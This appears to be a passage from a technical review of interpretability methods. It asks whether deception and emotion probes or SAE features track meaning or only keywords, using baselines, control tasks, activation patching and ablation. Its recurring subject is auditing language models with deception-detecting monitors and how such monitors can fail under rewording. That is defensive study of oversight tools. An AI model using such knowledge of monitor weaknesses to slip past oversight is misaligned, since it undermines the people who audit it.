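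Most published tests compare only the first cell with the last. That difference always equals $M + W$. Here it is high, at $0.92 - 0.04 = 0.88$, but a feature with a meaning effect of 0.565 and a word effect of 0.315 would get the same score. The difference between the other two cells, $p_{01} - p_{10}$, equals $W - M$. It is 0.25 in this case, so the word effect is larger.

An auditor who wants to use the feature as an alarm will care more about its errors. The feature fails to fire on 65 per cent of deceptive texts without the usual words (the miss rate) and fires on 60 per cent of honest texts with them (the false-alarm rate). In an ordinary collection, where the words appear in 95 per cent of deceptive texts and 5 per cent of honest ones, the overall miss and false-alarm rates would be only about 11 and 7 per cent, so the feature would look usable.

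Both rates depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. With $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the scores of a random deceptive and a random honest text, and ties counted as half,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. If the auditor records only whether the feature fired, the formula reduces to one half plus half the difference between the two firing rates. The score is 0.94 for the first cell against the last, but 0.375, worse than random guessing, for deceptive texts without the words against honest texts with them.

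AUROC can also hide a failure. Suppose removing the keywords lowers the score of every text, deceptive or honest, by the same amount. The texts keep the same ranking, so AUROC among the keyword-free texts stays the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold may now miss nearly all the deceptive ones. Error rates at a threshold chosen in advance are therefore worth reporting too.

The auditor still needs to know how much the results depend on these particular scenarios. A common method is the bootstrap. A computer draws 100 scenarios at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the effects. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results for each effect gives an interval. All four versions of a scenario should stay together in each draw because they share most of their content.

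If the 400 texts were independent, the uncertainty would be about ±0.075 for the meaning effect of 0.315 and about ±0.15 for the interaction. 100 scenarios are therefore too few to estimate the interaction precisely.

Resampling tokens instead of scenarios would repeat the mistake Clark found in psychology. With 80 tokens per text, the interval could shrink to about a ninth of its proper width without any new evidence. The instructions around the texts are also a sample. Noël found that comparisons between models improved considerably with more wordings of the instructions but hardly at all with more test items.

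### How far the words alone can go

Filling all four cells well takes a lot of work, and many studies have only an ordinary collection of labelled texts. A surface baseline shows how much such a collection can reveal. This baseline is a classifier given only the text, and it is trained and tested on the same examples as the probe. The simplest kind, a bag of words, counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order.

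*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a more thorough set of baselines for prompts labelled safe or unsafe. One classifier uses single words, another uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and a third uses sequences of three to five characters. A fourth baseline uses only the length of the prompt. The three classifiers are the same type as the probe, so a difference in scores can't come from a better classification method. The character-sequence classifier scored highest, so it became the baseline for the probes to beat.

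A probe trained on the average of a text's input embeddings (the starting vectors of its tokens) is often a harder baseline to beat. Related words tend to have similar vectors, so the probe may respond to "fib" even if only "lie" appeared in its training data. It still has no access to word order or context.

Noël found that a bag-of-words classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary user requests with an AUROC of 0.993 in a dataset that several studies had used to score probes. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated a test prompt, while "write" and "message" indicated a user request. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe found anything other than these words, though the result doesn't prove that the probes in those studies relied on them.

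Sometimes a probe clearly outperforms text baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports probes that predict which capabilities a model needs to answer a query. On ordinary queries, the probe on Llama 3.1 was right 94 per cent of the time and the best text baseline 86 per cent. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60 per cent and the best baseline to 39. The probe's lead grew from 8 points to 22, so it was evidently using information that the baselines could not detect. But its accuracy also fell by 34 points, so the misleading wording probably affected it too.

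*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives a second example, in which probes were used to find unsafe texts missed by a safety classifier. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught between 29 and 81 per cent of these texts. A baseline that used short sequences of words caught between 7 and 56 per cent, and was at least 21 percentage points below the probes in every combination.

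A network with random weights is another useful baseline because it has learned nothing about any concept. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations on one of nine sentences and trained a probe to find which one. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time, but the probe was right 37 per cent of the time on a network with random weights. Without that baseline, a researcher might have credited the whole result to what the model had learned.

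### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. With enough examples, it can memorise which label goes with each word, even if the model represents only the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, using probes that predict parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. No model represents these random tags, so the probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word.

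A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was barely more accurate on the real task, and its high score is weaker evidence about the model because the network could memorise almost anything.

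Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe's small advantage there may come from recognising words rather than from a better representation of grammar. An auditor who picks a layer for a deception probe by accuracy alone could likewise end up with a probe that recognises words rather than deception.

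*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the method because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes it a strange comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74 per cent on random tags. It was the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels using the activations, which penalises probes that have to memorise a lot.

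Random labels are still useful if the control matches the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that might have relied on where in a chain of reasoning an activation came from. In one control, all activations at the same position had the same random label. For a deception probe, an auditor could give each scenario a random label. If the probe learns these labels and applies them correctly to new texts about the same scenarios, it could also have scored well on the real task by recognising scenarios.

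### Has the probe failed, or has the information gone?

Suppose a probe trained to distinguish deceptive from honest texts has an AUROC of 0.99 on the original texts and 0.60 on paraphrases. The activations for the paraphrases may no longer separate the two classes, or they may still separate them along a direction that the probe doesn't use. Reports often treat these two cases as the same finding.

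*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a drop of this kind. In models trained on wrong answers, a direction for honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions and between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing single words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. These scores show that the direction doesn't carry over to paraphrases, but not whether a new probe trained on paraphrases would have succeeded.

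Stacey and colleagues found that their linear probes also did badly on new datasets. The probes did well again when trained and tested on each dataset separately, so the information was still there, but its relation to the activations had changed. Rubin and colleagues likewise warn that their probes were sensitive to changes in the text and in sentence numbering.

There are three main outcomes:

| Original probe on reworded texts | Probe retrained on reworded texts | What it suggests |
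|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The probe survives this rewording |
| Fails | Succeeds | The distinction is present, but the original probe can't read it |
| Fails | Fails | This kind of probe can't find the distinction at this layer and position, or the new texts no longer convey it |

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes both kinds of failure in models that were still being trained. Even newly trained probes lost accuracy under one training objective, which showed that it had removed the information. In nine other cases old probes stopped working, but a simple transformation of the activations, fitted without labels, restored their performance each time. An auditor could try fitting a similar transformation to the pooled activations of original texts and their paraphrases.

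A retrained probe needs the same checks as the first one, because it may have learned new surface cues from the reworded texts. It should be compared with the same baselines and tested on texts from scenarios that were not in its training data. Ideally, the test texts should also be reworded by a different method from the one used for the training texts.

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because the problem may lie in the texts. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) deals with this problem in models trained on a numerical prediction task. When the data changed, the share of variation that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which could mean either that the representation had become worse or that the new data contained less of the information. The paper therefore compares each score with a floor, the score achievable from surface information alone, and with a ceiling. For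 paraphrased texts, the surface baseline can serve as the floor and the accuracy of human readers as a rough ceiling. If readers recognise only 80 per cent of the paraphrased lies, a probe that finds 78 per cent is close to the ceiling.

The right test depends on the auditor's purpose. A monitor in daily use has fixed weights, so it has to work on new wording without retraining. Someone who wants to know whether the model represents deception at all should train a new probe. An SAE feature is also fixed, and if it fails on new wording, the auditor can train a probe on the same layer to check whether its activations contain the distinction.

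### What can go wrong in writing the texts

Researchers often have a language model do the rewriting, and the model introduces unintended changes. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from dangerous requests while keeping their structure, so that a request about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The new request is harmless but also ungrammatical, and a probe could respond to the grammatical error.

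Devbunova had another model turn users' questions into multiple-choice items, and some of the results contained "Answer:" fields that the model had already filled in. With these fields, a probe classified 55 to 70 per cent of the items as tests. After Devbunova removed them, the figure rose to 94 or 95 per cent, so the stray text had obscured part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. As a precaution, experimenters can pass the texts in all four cells through the same rewriting model, including those that don't need rewriting, so that they share its style.

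Paraphrases can also change the meaning. "I told her the money was still there" is a lie if the speaker has spent it, but "I thought the money was still there" describes a mistake. Other paraphrases keep too much of the original wording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reworded answers only by adding an opening such as "To be precise" or "Simply put". The difference between correct and incorrect answers survived, which shows that the openings had little effect. But the original words were all still there, so the test could not show whether the probe depended on them.

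Filtering out texts that contain keywords doesn't always separate word from meaning. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained a bag-of-words classifier to detect toxic messages and then removed every test message that contained any of its 50 most predictive words. Its AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.751, still far above chance, because the remaining words also helped identify toxic messages. The same filter removed every jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) from the jailbreak test set. In such a case, a researcher has to write new texts to fill the missing cell.

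Texts that avoid the obvious words may also be unusual, and a probe might fail on them for that reason alone. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) proposes measuring how well a model's activations separate true from false statements as the wording moves further from the model's training data. An auditor can estimate how unusual each text is from the probability the model assigns to it, then compare keyword-free stories with equally unusual texts that contain the keywords.

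## Does a language model carry wording and meaning separately?

Dividing a feature's response into a word effect and a meaning effect assumes that a model can represent a word separately from its meaning, which isn't obvious. A model could translate "lemon" into Italian by linking the two words directly, without a shared representation of a lemon. A probe can't settle this, because it shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may never use. The best evidence comes from experiments that alter the activations while the model is running.

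### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation switches off a component of the model to find out which tasks depend on it. Researchers often replace the component's output with its average over many unrelated texts, because setting it to zero could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the task. If performance drops, the task depended on the component, but the component may matter even without a drop, because another one may be able to do the same job.

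Activation patching copies information instead of removing it. The model first processes a source text $S$, and the researchers store its activations. The model then processes a target text $T$, and the researchers overwrite one of its activations with a stored one:

$$h_i^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

Here $j$ is the layer, and $i$ and $i'$ are the positions of the tokens in the two texts. The model finishes processing the target text with the altered activation. If its output now resembles its output for the source text, the copied numbers carried the information that caused the resemblance.

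### Two ways to copy a word

Each layer's attention part consists of separate units, called heads, that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, has 1,024 of them. Researchers already knew that some heads copy text one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words.

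The researchers illustrate their method with the bird name "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w". The researchers took each head's output just before the second "w" and patched it into a run whose first half contained different random tokens. They measured how much the patch raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead. A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" has probably carried the whole word. To find the token heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

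Few heads scored highly on both measures. Token heads and concept heads also attend to different positions. When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend mostly to "window", the next token to copy. The concept heads attend mostly to "ane", where the model has first processed the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated each kind of head while the model worked through lists of ten words. In some tasks it had to copy the list, and in others it had to give translations, synonyms or antonyms. For Llama 2 7B the results were:

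| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is more informative than either half alone. If ablating the concept heads had damaged the model in general, it would probably have impaired nonsense copying too. If translation were just a more fragile task, both ablations would probably have impaired it. An ablation without effect proves little. In the middle row, for example, neither ablation stops the model from copying English words, because it can do so by either route.

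The name "dual-route" comes from research on reading. In dual-route accounts, a reader can convert letters into sounds or go directly from the whole written word to its meaning. In 1966 Marshall and Newcombe described a man with a brain injury who read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could apparently still reach the meanings of words but not their spelling or sound. This condition is called deep dyslexia.

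A model without its token heads makes similar errors. Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 of these heads in Llama 2 and asked it to copy a sentence. The model moved phrases around, changed "in many cases" to "many times" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama 3 8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote different code that does the same thing. The analogy with reading is loose, since the model is copying text and uses tokens instead of letters, but the errors are hard to explain unless something other than the exact wording guides the copying.

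The division is less clear in other cases. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating the token heads also worsened performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on far less text than the other three models in the study, and the researchers suggest that its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. Even in Llama 2, ablating the concept heads harmed translation less when the words were single tokens. Common words such as "lie" are often single tokens, so the division may be weakest for some of the words that matter most to an auditor.

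### Moving a concept between translations

If a model represents a concept separately from its wording, researchers should be able to move the concept into another language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. In one example, the source prompt is to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt is to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time.

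Patching at any layer up to 11 made no difference, and the model still answered with the Chinese word for "lemon". Patching at layers 12 to 16 made it answer "limone", the Italian word for "lemon". Patching after layer 16 made it answer "libro", the Italian word for "book". The output language and the concept therefore reach the last token at different depths, and a patch in between can change the language without changing the concept.

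These results still allow for a model that stores "book" separately for each language and translates between each pair of languages. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues took the activations of the word for "book" from several prompts, each with a different pair of languages, and patched in their average. Suppose each activation is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell}$. The average over $k$ prompts is then

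$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging representations across languages blurs the language part and leaves the concept intact. This averaging raised the probability of the Chinese word for "book". Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages produced no such rise. If language and concept were inseparable, the average across languages would mix incompatible representations, and translation should get worse. Six other models also translated better from the average across languages.

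Feucht and colleagues connected this result to their concept heads. They used one prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and another for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they copied the outputs of the 80 highest-scoring concept heads from the first prompt into the second, Llama 2 wrote the Chinese word for "child". Copying the outputs of a different group of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but not the concept.

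But the rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment with 398 concepts on EuroLLM, a small European model, at 26 points during its training. Native speakers then examined the model's answers. The French word "avocat" can mean either a lawyer or an avocado, and without a patch the model translated it as "avocado" when the expected answer was "attorney". The patch corrected this because it came from other languages, such as Spanish, that have different words for the two meanings. It clarified which meaning was intended, but didn't show that the model had become better at translating. Körner and colleagues still found that patches across languages worked from early in training, so their criticism of the improvement doesn't cast doubt on the existence of shared representations.

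A successful patch may also carry something other than content. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and patched the last token's activation from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they patched in activations from unrelated sentences. In Gemma 3 4B, a patch at layer 16 could switch the output to English and raise its similarity to the correct translation by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale. An activation from an unrelated sentence produced the same improvement, so the patch evidently carried an instruction to write in English, and the model took the content from its own prompt.

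The matching sentence began to do better than an unrelated one at layer 17. Without the unrelated sentences, the researchers could have mistaken the switch to English for a transfer of meaning. Multiple-choice questions about a passage showed a similar change, with accuracy under a matching patch rising from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. With a patch from another question, accuracy stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Because the answers are single letters, the matching patch may have carried only the right letter rather than an understanding of the passage.

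### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Translation prompts might encourage a model to use shared representations because they require it to move between languages. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used a task without translation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, keeping each prompt and its answer in the same language. They used a tool related to the sparse autoencoder to find active features and trace how these influence one another and the answer.

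In all three languages, features for the idea of smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Separate features kept track of the language, partly from the style of the opening quotation mark, and helped to select the word "large" or its equivalent. The researchers tested this account by replacing each part in turn:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
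- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the features that detect the language. The model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

The first two results are hard to explain if the model only links words to other words, because features taken from English text produced correct French and Chinese answers. But the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as in the original prompt to change the answer, and the researchers made them six times as strong. The experiment therefore shows what the features can do at unusual strengths, but is weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute.

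The three computations also differed in places. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the diagrams, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three. The features for largeness also promoted "large" and "big" more directly than their French or Chinese equivalents, and Anthropic's researchers describe English as the model's default output. So a representation shared by several languages can still favour the words of one of them.

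Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, but some have trained smaller models on different mixtures of languages and analysed them with the same kind of tool. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that representations in these models are nearly identical across languages and that language-specific processing occurs in the later layers. But how much models share concepts between distant languages seems to depend on their training, as *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found for English and Mandarin.

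### Grammatical features shared by many languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used ablation to test whether SAE features are shared across languages. They used sentences in 23 languages to test Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a model designed to be multilingual. For each language, they trained probes to detect grammatical properties such as plural number, past tense or feminine gender. They then identified the 32 SAE features that most influenced each probe.

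Probes for the same property in different languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. When the researchers ablated every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes fell to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced accuracy to 64 per cent, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

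This ablation shows what the probes rely on, which may differ from what the model relies on. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single features while the model was translating. They could often turn a singular into a plural or the present into the past, usually without affecting other grammatical properties. But some features that strongly influenced a probe had much less influence on what the model wrote. The researchers also often had to set features far above their normal range.

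The study also shows that a feature can be shared across languages without representing meaning. The word for "table" is feminine in French and Spanish but masculine in German, so its gender is not part of its meaning. A feature for feminine gender could respond to both "la table" and "la mesa" and so pass a translation test between French and Spanish, even though it detects a grammatical property of the words. Safety features could have the same problem. Fraudulent emails probably have similar layouts and stock phrases in many languages, so a feature that fires on them in all of these languages might be responding to the genre rather than to the fraud.

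### Where each kind of information is easiest to read

If wording and meaning were easiest to read in different layers, an auditor might avoid word detectors by choosing the right layer. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) studied this with 58 psycholinguistic properties of English words, including frequency, concreteness and pleasantness. They trained linear probes to predict these values from every layer of ten models and measured the probes' selectivity, using shuffled values as the control task.

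On average, frequency and similar properties were easiest to read in earlier layers, and pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning in later ones. This order was broadly similar across the ten models. The final layer was never the best for reading any property in any model, presumably because it specialises in predicting the next token. An auditor who reads only the final layer would therefore probably miss information that is easier to find in other layers.

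But the location depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the activations. They presented each word by itself, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", or in 50 sentences from the web, averaging the activations across the sentences. Probe performance peaked more sharply, and in later layers, when words were presented alone. With context, the probes kept 80 to 90 per cent of their best performance through much of the network. The choice of method made about as much difference as the choice of model, and Tikhomirova and Wulff warn against inferring location from a single method.

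The flat curves suggest that later layers keep most of the information about the word. A later peak for pleasantness does not show that those layers represent meaning independently of wording, because a probe could still predict the rating from the word's identity.

### From single words to deception

The patching and ablation results make it very likely that models have partly separate mechanisms for wording and meaning, at least for simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues say that more complex concepts might behave differently, and Körner and colleagues tested only nouns. Deception usually isn't a property of any one word. To recognise the lie in "I told her the money was still there. I had spent it in March", a model has to combine the two sentences. Concept heads could supply the meanings of "money" and "spent", but none of these experiments tests whether the model then represents the lie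 independently of its wording.

Even if a language model carries wording and meaning separately, a particular deception feature may still respond to words, because the same activation contains both kinds of information. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, separated wording from meaning by transforming Llama 2's activations with the weights of either the concept heads or the token heads. Calculations such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time with the concept heads, compared with 47 per cent for the original activations. The token heads preserved the form of the word, so that coding − code + dance gave "dancing".

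SAEs and probes usually work on the untransformed activation, and nothing in their training favors the concept part. An auditor could train a deception probe on only the part that the concept heads use. This would be worth testing, but the evidence that the transformation separates wording from meaning comes from word analogies. The auditor would also still need keyword-free and cue-only texts.

A feature can also represent something clearly at a point where it has no effect on the output. Qian and Scherrer found SAE features in Gemma that distinguished between closely related output languages, but interventions at the same token didn't change the language the model wrote in. A dictionary of features can also miss a signal that the model uses, since adding a single direction to the activations caused the switch to English, but no set of SAE features reproduced the effect.

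Patching can test more directly whether a model represents deception separately from the words that usually accompany it. An auditor could copy activations from a lie told without those words into a matched honest text, then ask the model whether the speaker was honest. Researchers have patched between emotional texts with and without keywords in a similar way. Because any patch might disturb the answer, the auditor would also patch in activations from an unrelated honest text as a control. If only the patch from the lie changes the answer, the auditor can repeat it while holding the deception feature at its value in the matched honest text, to check whether that feature accounts for the change.

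## Do emotion features respond when no emotion word is present?

Emotion is a good subject for keyword removal because a writer can make readers recognise grief or rage by describing only what happened. According to Keeman, earlier studies of emotion inside language models all used texts with explicit emotion words, such as "I was devastated". *Whether, Not Which* runs the same kind of analysis on texts without such words.

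### Ninety-six stories

Keeman wrote 12 short stories for each of eight emotions without naming the emotion: grief, rage, terror, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. In one grief story, a table is set for two, with one "plate untouched, the coffee cold", and a photograph and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. Each emotion arises in three kinds of situation. Grief, for example, follows a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Another 96 stories cover the same topics without the emotion. For comparison, 80 texts from an existing collection do name the emotion.

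The six models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions. Every prompt asked the model to name the emotion in a text, and Keeman read the activation at the colon after "Answer". A probe trained to separate emotional stories from neutral ones had an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 in every model. It reached this level in the third to sixth layer.

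Telling the eight emotions apart was harder. The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer.

| Model | Emotion words present | Emotion words absent | Trained with the words, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama 1B base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Llama 8B base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |
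| Gemma 9B base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |

Keeman's main result is the drop of 1 to 7 per cent between the first two columns of scores. Keeman concludes that models can detect that a story is emotional without any emotion word, but rely partly on such words to tell which emotion it is. The last column matters more to an auditor, because Keeman trained a new probe on the keyword-free stories for the second column, whereas an auditor with a probe built from ordinary text would have to use it unchanged. Its AUROC would fall by 0.06 to 0.19. Training on the keyword-free stories and testing on the other texts worked better in all six models, with scores from 0.924 to 0.961, so an auditor who has the resources to write such stories should probably train on them too.

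The drop may not be entirely due to the missing words. Members of the public wrote the texts with emotion words and one psychologist wrote the stories, so the two sets also differ in style. The scores in the second column could be too high. Keeman describes ordinary cross-validation, which usually puts stories about the same situation in both the training and the test data. A probe that had learned to associate urns and funerals with grief would do well on another story about a death. Training on stories about deaths and ruined careers, then testing on stories about ended relationships, would rule this out.

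Keeman checked whether stories of the same emotion, such as grief, resembled one another across topics more than they resembled stories of other emotions. None of the 48 comparisons (eight emotions in six models) remained significant after correction for the number of tests. With only four stories per topic, the test had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size observed, so the result is weak evidence either way. More clearly, in four of the six models the activations grouped more by whether a text contained emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed.

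### What did the patches carry?

Keeman also copied activations from texts that name an emotion into prompts containing stories with no emotion keywords. All 17 pairs with different emotions, such as a rage text copied into a grief story, succeeded at the best layer, compared with at most seven of the eight pairs with the same emotion. Keeman infers that the copied activations carry a general signal that something emotionally important is happening, which helps the model name the emotion in the story.

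That inference depends on what counts as a successful patch. The paper defines success as a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text. A successful patch from rage into grief would then have made the model more likely to answer "rage", so the patch would have carried a specific emotion. This would also explain why patches between texts with the same emotion did worse, since a model that already answers "grief" can't shift much further towards it. Keeman's inference holds only if success means answering "grief" after a patch from rage into grief.

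Patching from a neutral text would have helped to decide between the two, because a neutral text should lack any general signal of emotional importance. Until someone runs that test, the patching result is weak evidence that detecting emotion and naming it are separate processes.

Keeman's ablations are somewhat more informative. In Llama 1B instruct, switching off attention in any one of 12 of the 16 layers cut accuracy on the keyword-free stories by more than 20 per cent. Only one layer had such an effect on texts with emotion words. The small model apparently needs most of its layers to name an emotion from the situation, which would be odd if it were only adding up suggestive words. But a harder task may simply be more sensitive to any damage, and in the larger models few single layers mattered for either set of texts.

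### The college-fund pair

Keeman's follow-up, *AIPsy-Affect*, is a set of texts for other researchers to use and tests no activations itself. Its 480 items include 192 keyword-free stories and a neutral partner for each. To write the partner, Keeman kept the people, objects, setting, sentence structure and approximate length of the original and replaced whatever made the situation emotional with something routine. The story about the emptied college fund and its partner are 82 and 81 words long:

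| | Angry version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| The papers | Lie on the floor where he threw them | Lie on the table where he sorted them |
| The account | Is empty | Has grown by four per cent |
| The brother | Signed for six withdrawals, each just under the reporting threshold | Co-signed the account, which has received six automatic deposits |
| That same week | The brother urged him to save more for the girl | The two of them met for dinner |
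| The phone | He picks it up, puts it down and picks it up again | He checks the online portal and returns to his spreadsheet |

The pair rules out words for anger as the explanation for a difference in response, but not the other words that differ between the two texts. "Thrown" and "withdrawal" suggest trouble, while "automatic", "portal" and "spreadsheet" suggest routine paperwork. If many of the neutral texts in the set use similar administrative language, a probe could score well by recognising that language and treating everything else as emotional, without detecting emotion.

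The remaining items are 48 stories of milder emotion, meant to show whether a feature's response grows with intensity, and the 48 vivid passages without human stakes. Keeman had already tried 24 such passages on the probe for emotional stories in Llama 1B instruct. At its best layer, the probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional stories. It classified none of them as emotional, and the highest score was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat. Vivid writing alone therefore doesn't trigger the probe. But the passages describe spectrometers, caves and vineyards, so they don't test whether it responds to words such as "died". Testing that would require cue-only sentences such as "His phone died while he was making a withdrawal, so he finished at the counter."

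### Three checks on the stories

Besides the word-based NRC lexicon and VADER, Keeman ran a small language model on the 480 texts. Other researchers had trained this model to classify emotions in Reddit comments, and it takes context into account. Keeman concludes that only this classifier identifies the keyword-free stories as more emotional than their partners.

The published statistics make the contrast look much smaller. Keeman compared the scores with a Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic $U$ counts how often an emotional story outscores a neutral one over all possible pairings. Dividing it by the number of pairings gives the AUROC:

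$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_2} = \frac{27{,}032}{192 \times 192} \approx 0.73$$

This is the value for the contextual classifier. The same calculation gives 0.69 for VADER, if a more negative score is treated as a sign of emotion, and 0.61 for the share of negative words in the NRC lexicon. VADER comes close to the contextual classifier even though it mostly adds up word scores and was not fitted to these stories.

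Keeman replies that VADER cannot be detecting the emotions, because it often scores negative emotions as positive and positive ones as negative. The typical rage story scores slightly above zero, and the typical admiration story scores below zero. But this doesn't resolve the concern about vocabulary, because separating emotional from neutral stories only requires some words to be more common in one group than in the other.

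The contextual classifier did much worse at naming the emotion. It correctly labelled 82.5 per cent of a comparison set of texts with emotion words, but only 5.2 per cent of the keyword-free stories, or about 10 of the 192. Guessing among its seven categories would have scored higher, at about 14 per cent, because the classifier labelled most of the stories as disgust, whatever their emotion. The missing keywords could explain this failure, but so could some stories not clearly conveying the intended emotion.

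Sosea and Caragea (2025) found a similar collapse with a harsher form of keyword removal. In *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models*, they repeatedly rephrased texts to remove emotional cues until BERT, an older and smaller language model, misclassified them. People then checked the labels. BERT scored 5 per cent on the resulting sets, and large language models beat it by 14 per cent. BERT's score is low by design, because its mistakes determined when the rephrasing stopped. The rephrasing did not depend on the larger models' mistakes, so their poor results suggest that Keeman's stories still contain many helpful cues.

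### How much could the vocabulary explain?

A word-count classifier trained on the same stories would provide a surface baseline, but neither of Keeman's papers reports one. The closest substitute is the probe at layer 0, which Keeman describes as effectively a bag-of-words classifier. At that layer, the probe gave the vivid neutral passages an average probability of 0.32 and classified some of them as emotional. These errors disappeared in later layers, so the model's processing evidently helps correct for misleading vocabulary. But the probe is a poor substitute because it uses only one position, while a word-count classifier uses every word. The probe's errors on 24 passages also don't show how well words alone would separate the 192 main stories.

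Results on other texts suggest that a word-count classifier might do well. Barenholtz used averaged word vectors to recognise emotions in stories that never name them, and also tested the method on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym shrank the collection by about a quarter but lowered the average AUROC only from roughly 0.80 to 0.79. In the stories, even a direction built only from the vector for the emotion's name picked the right one of twelve emotions 28 to 33 per cent of the time, well above chance.

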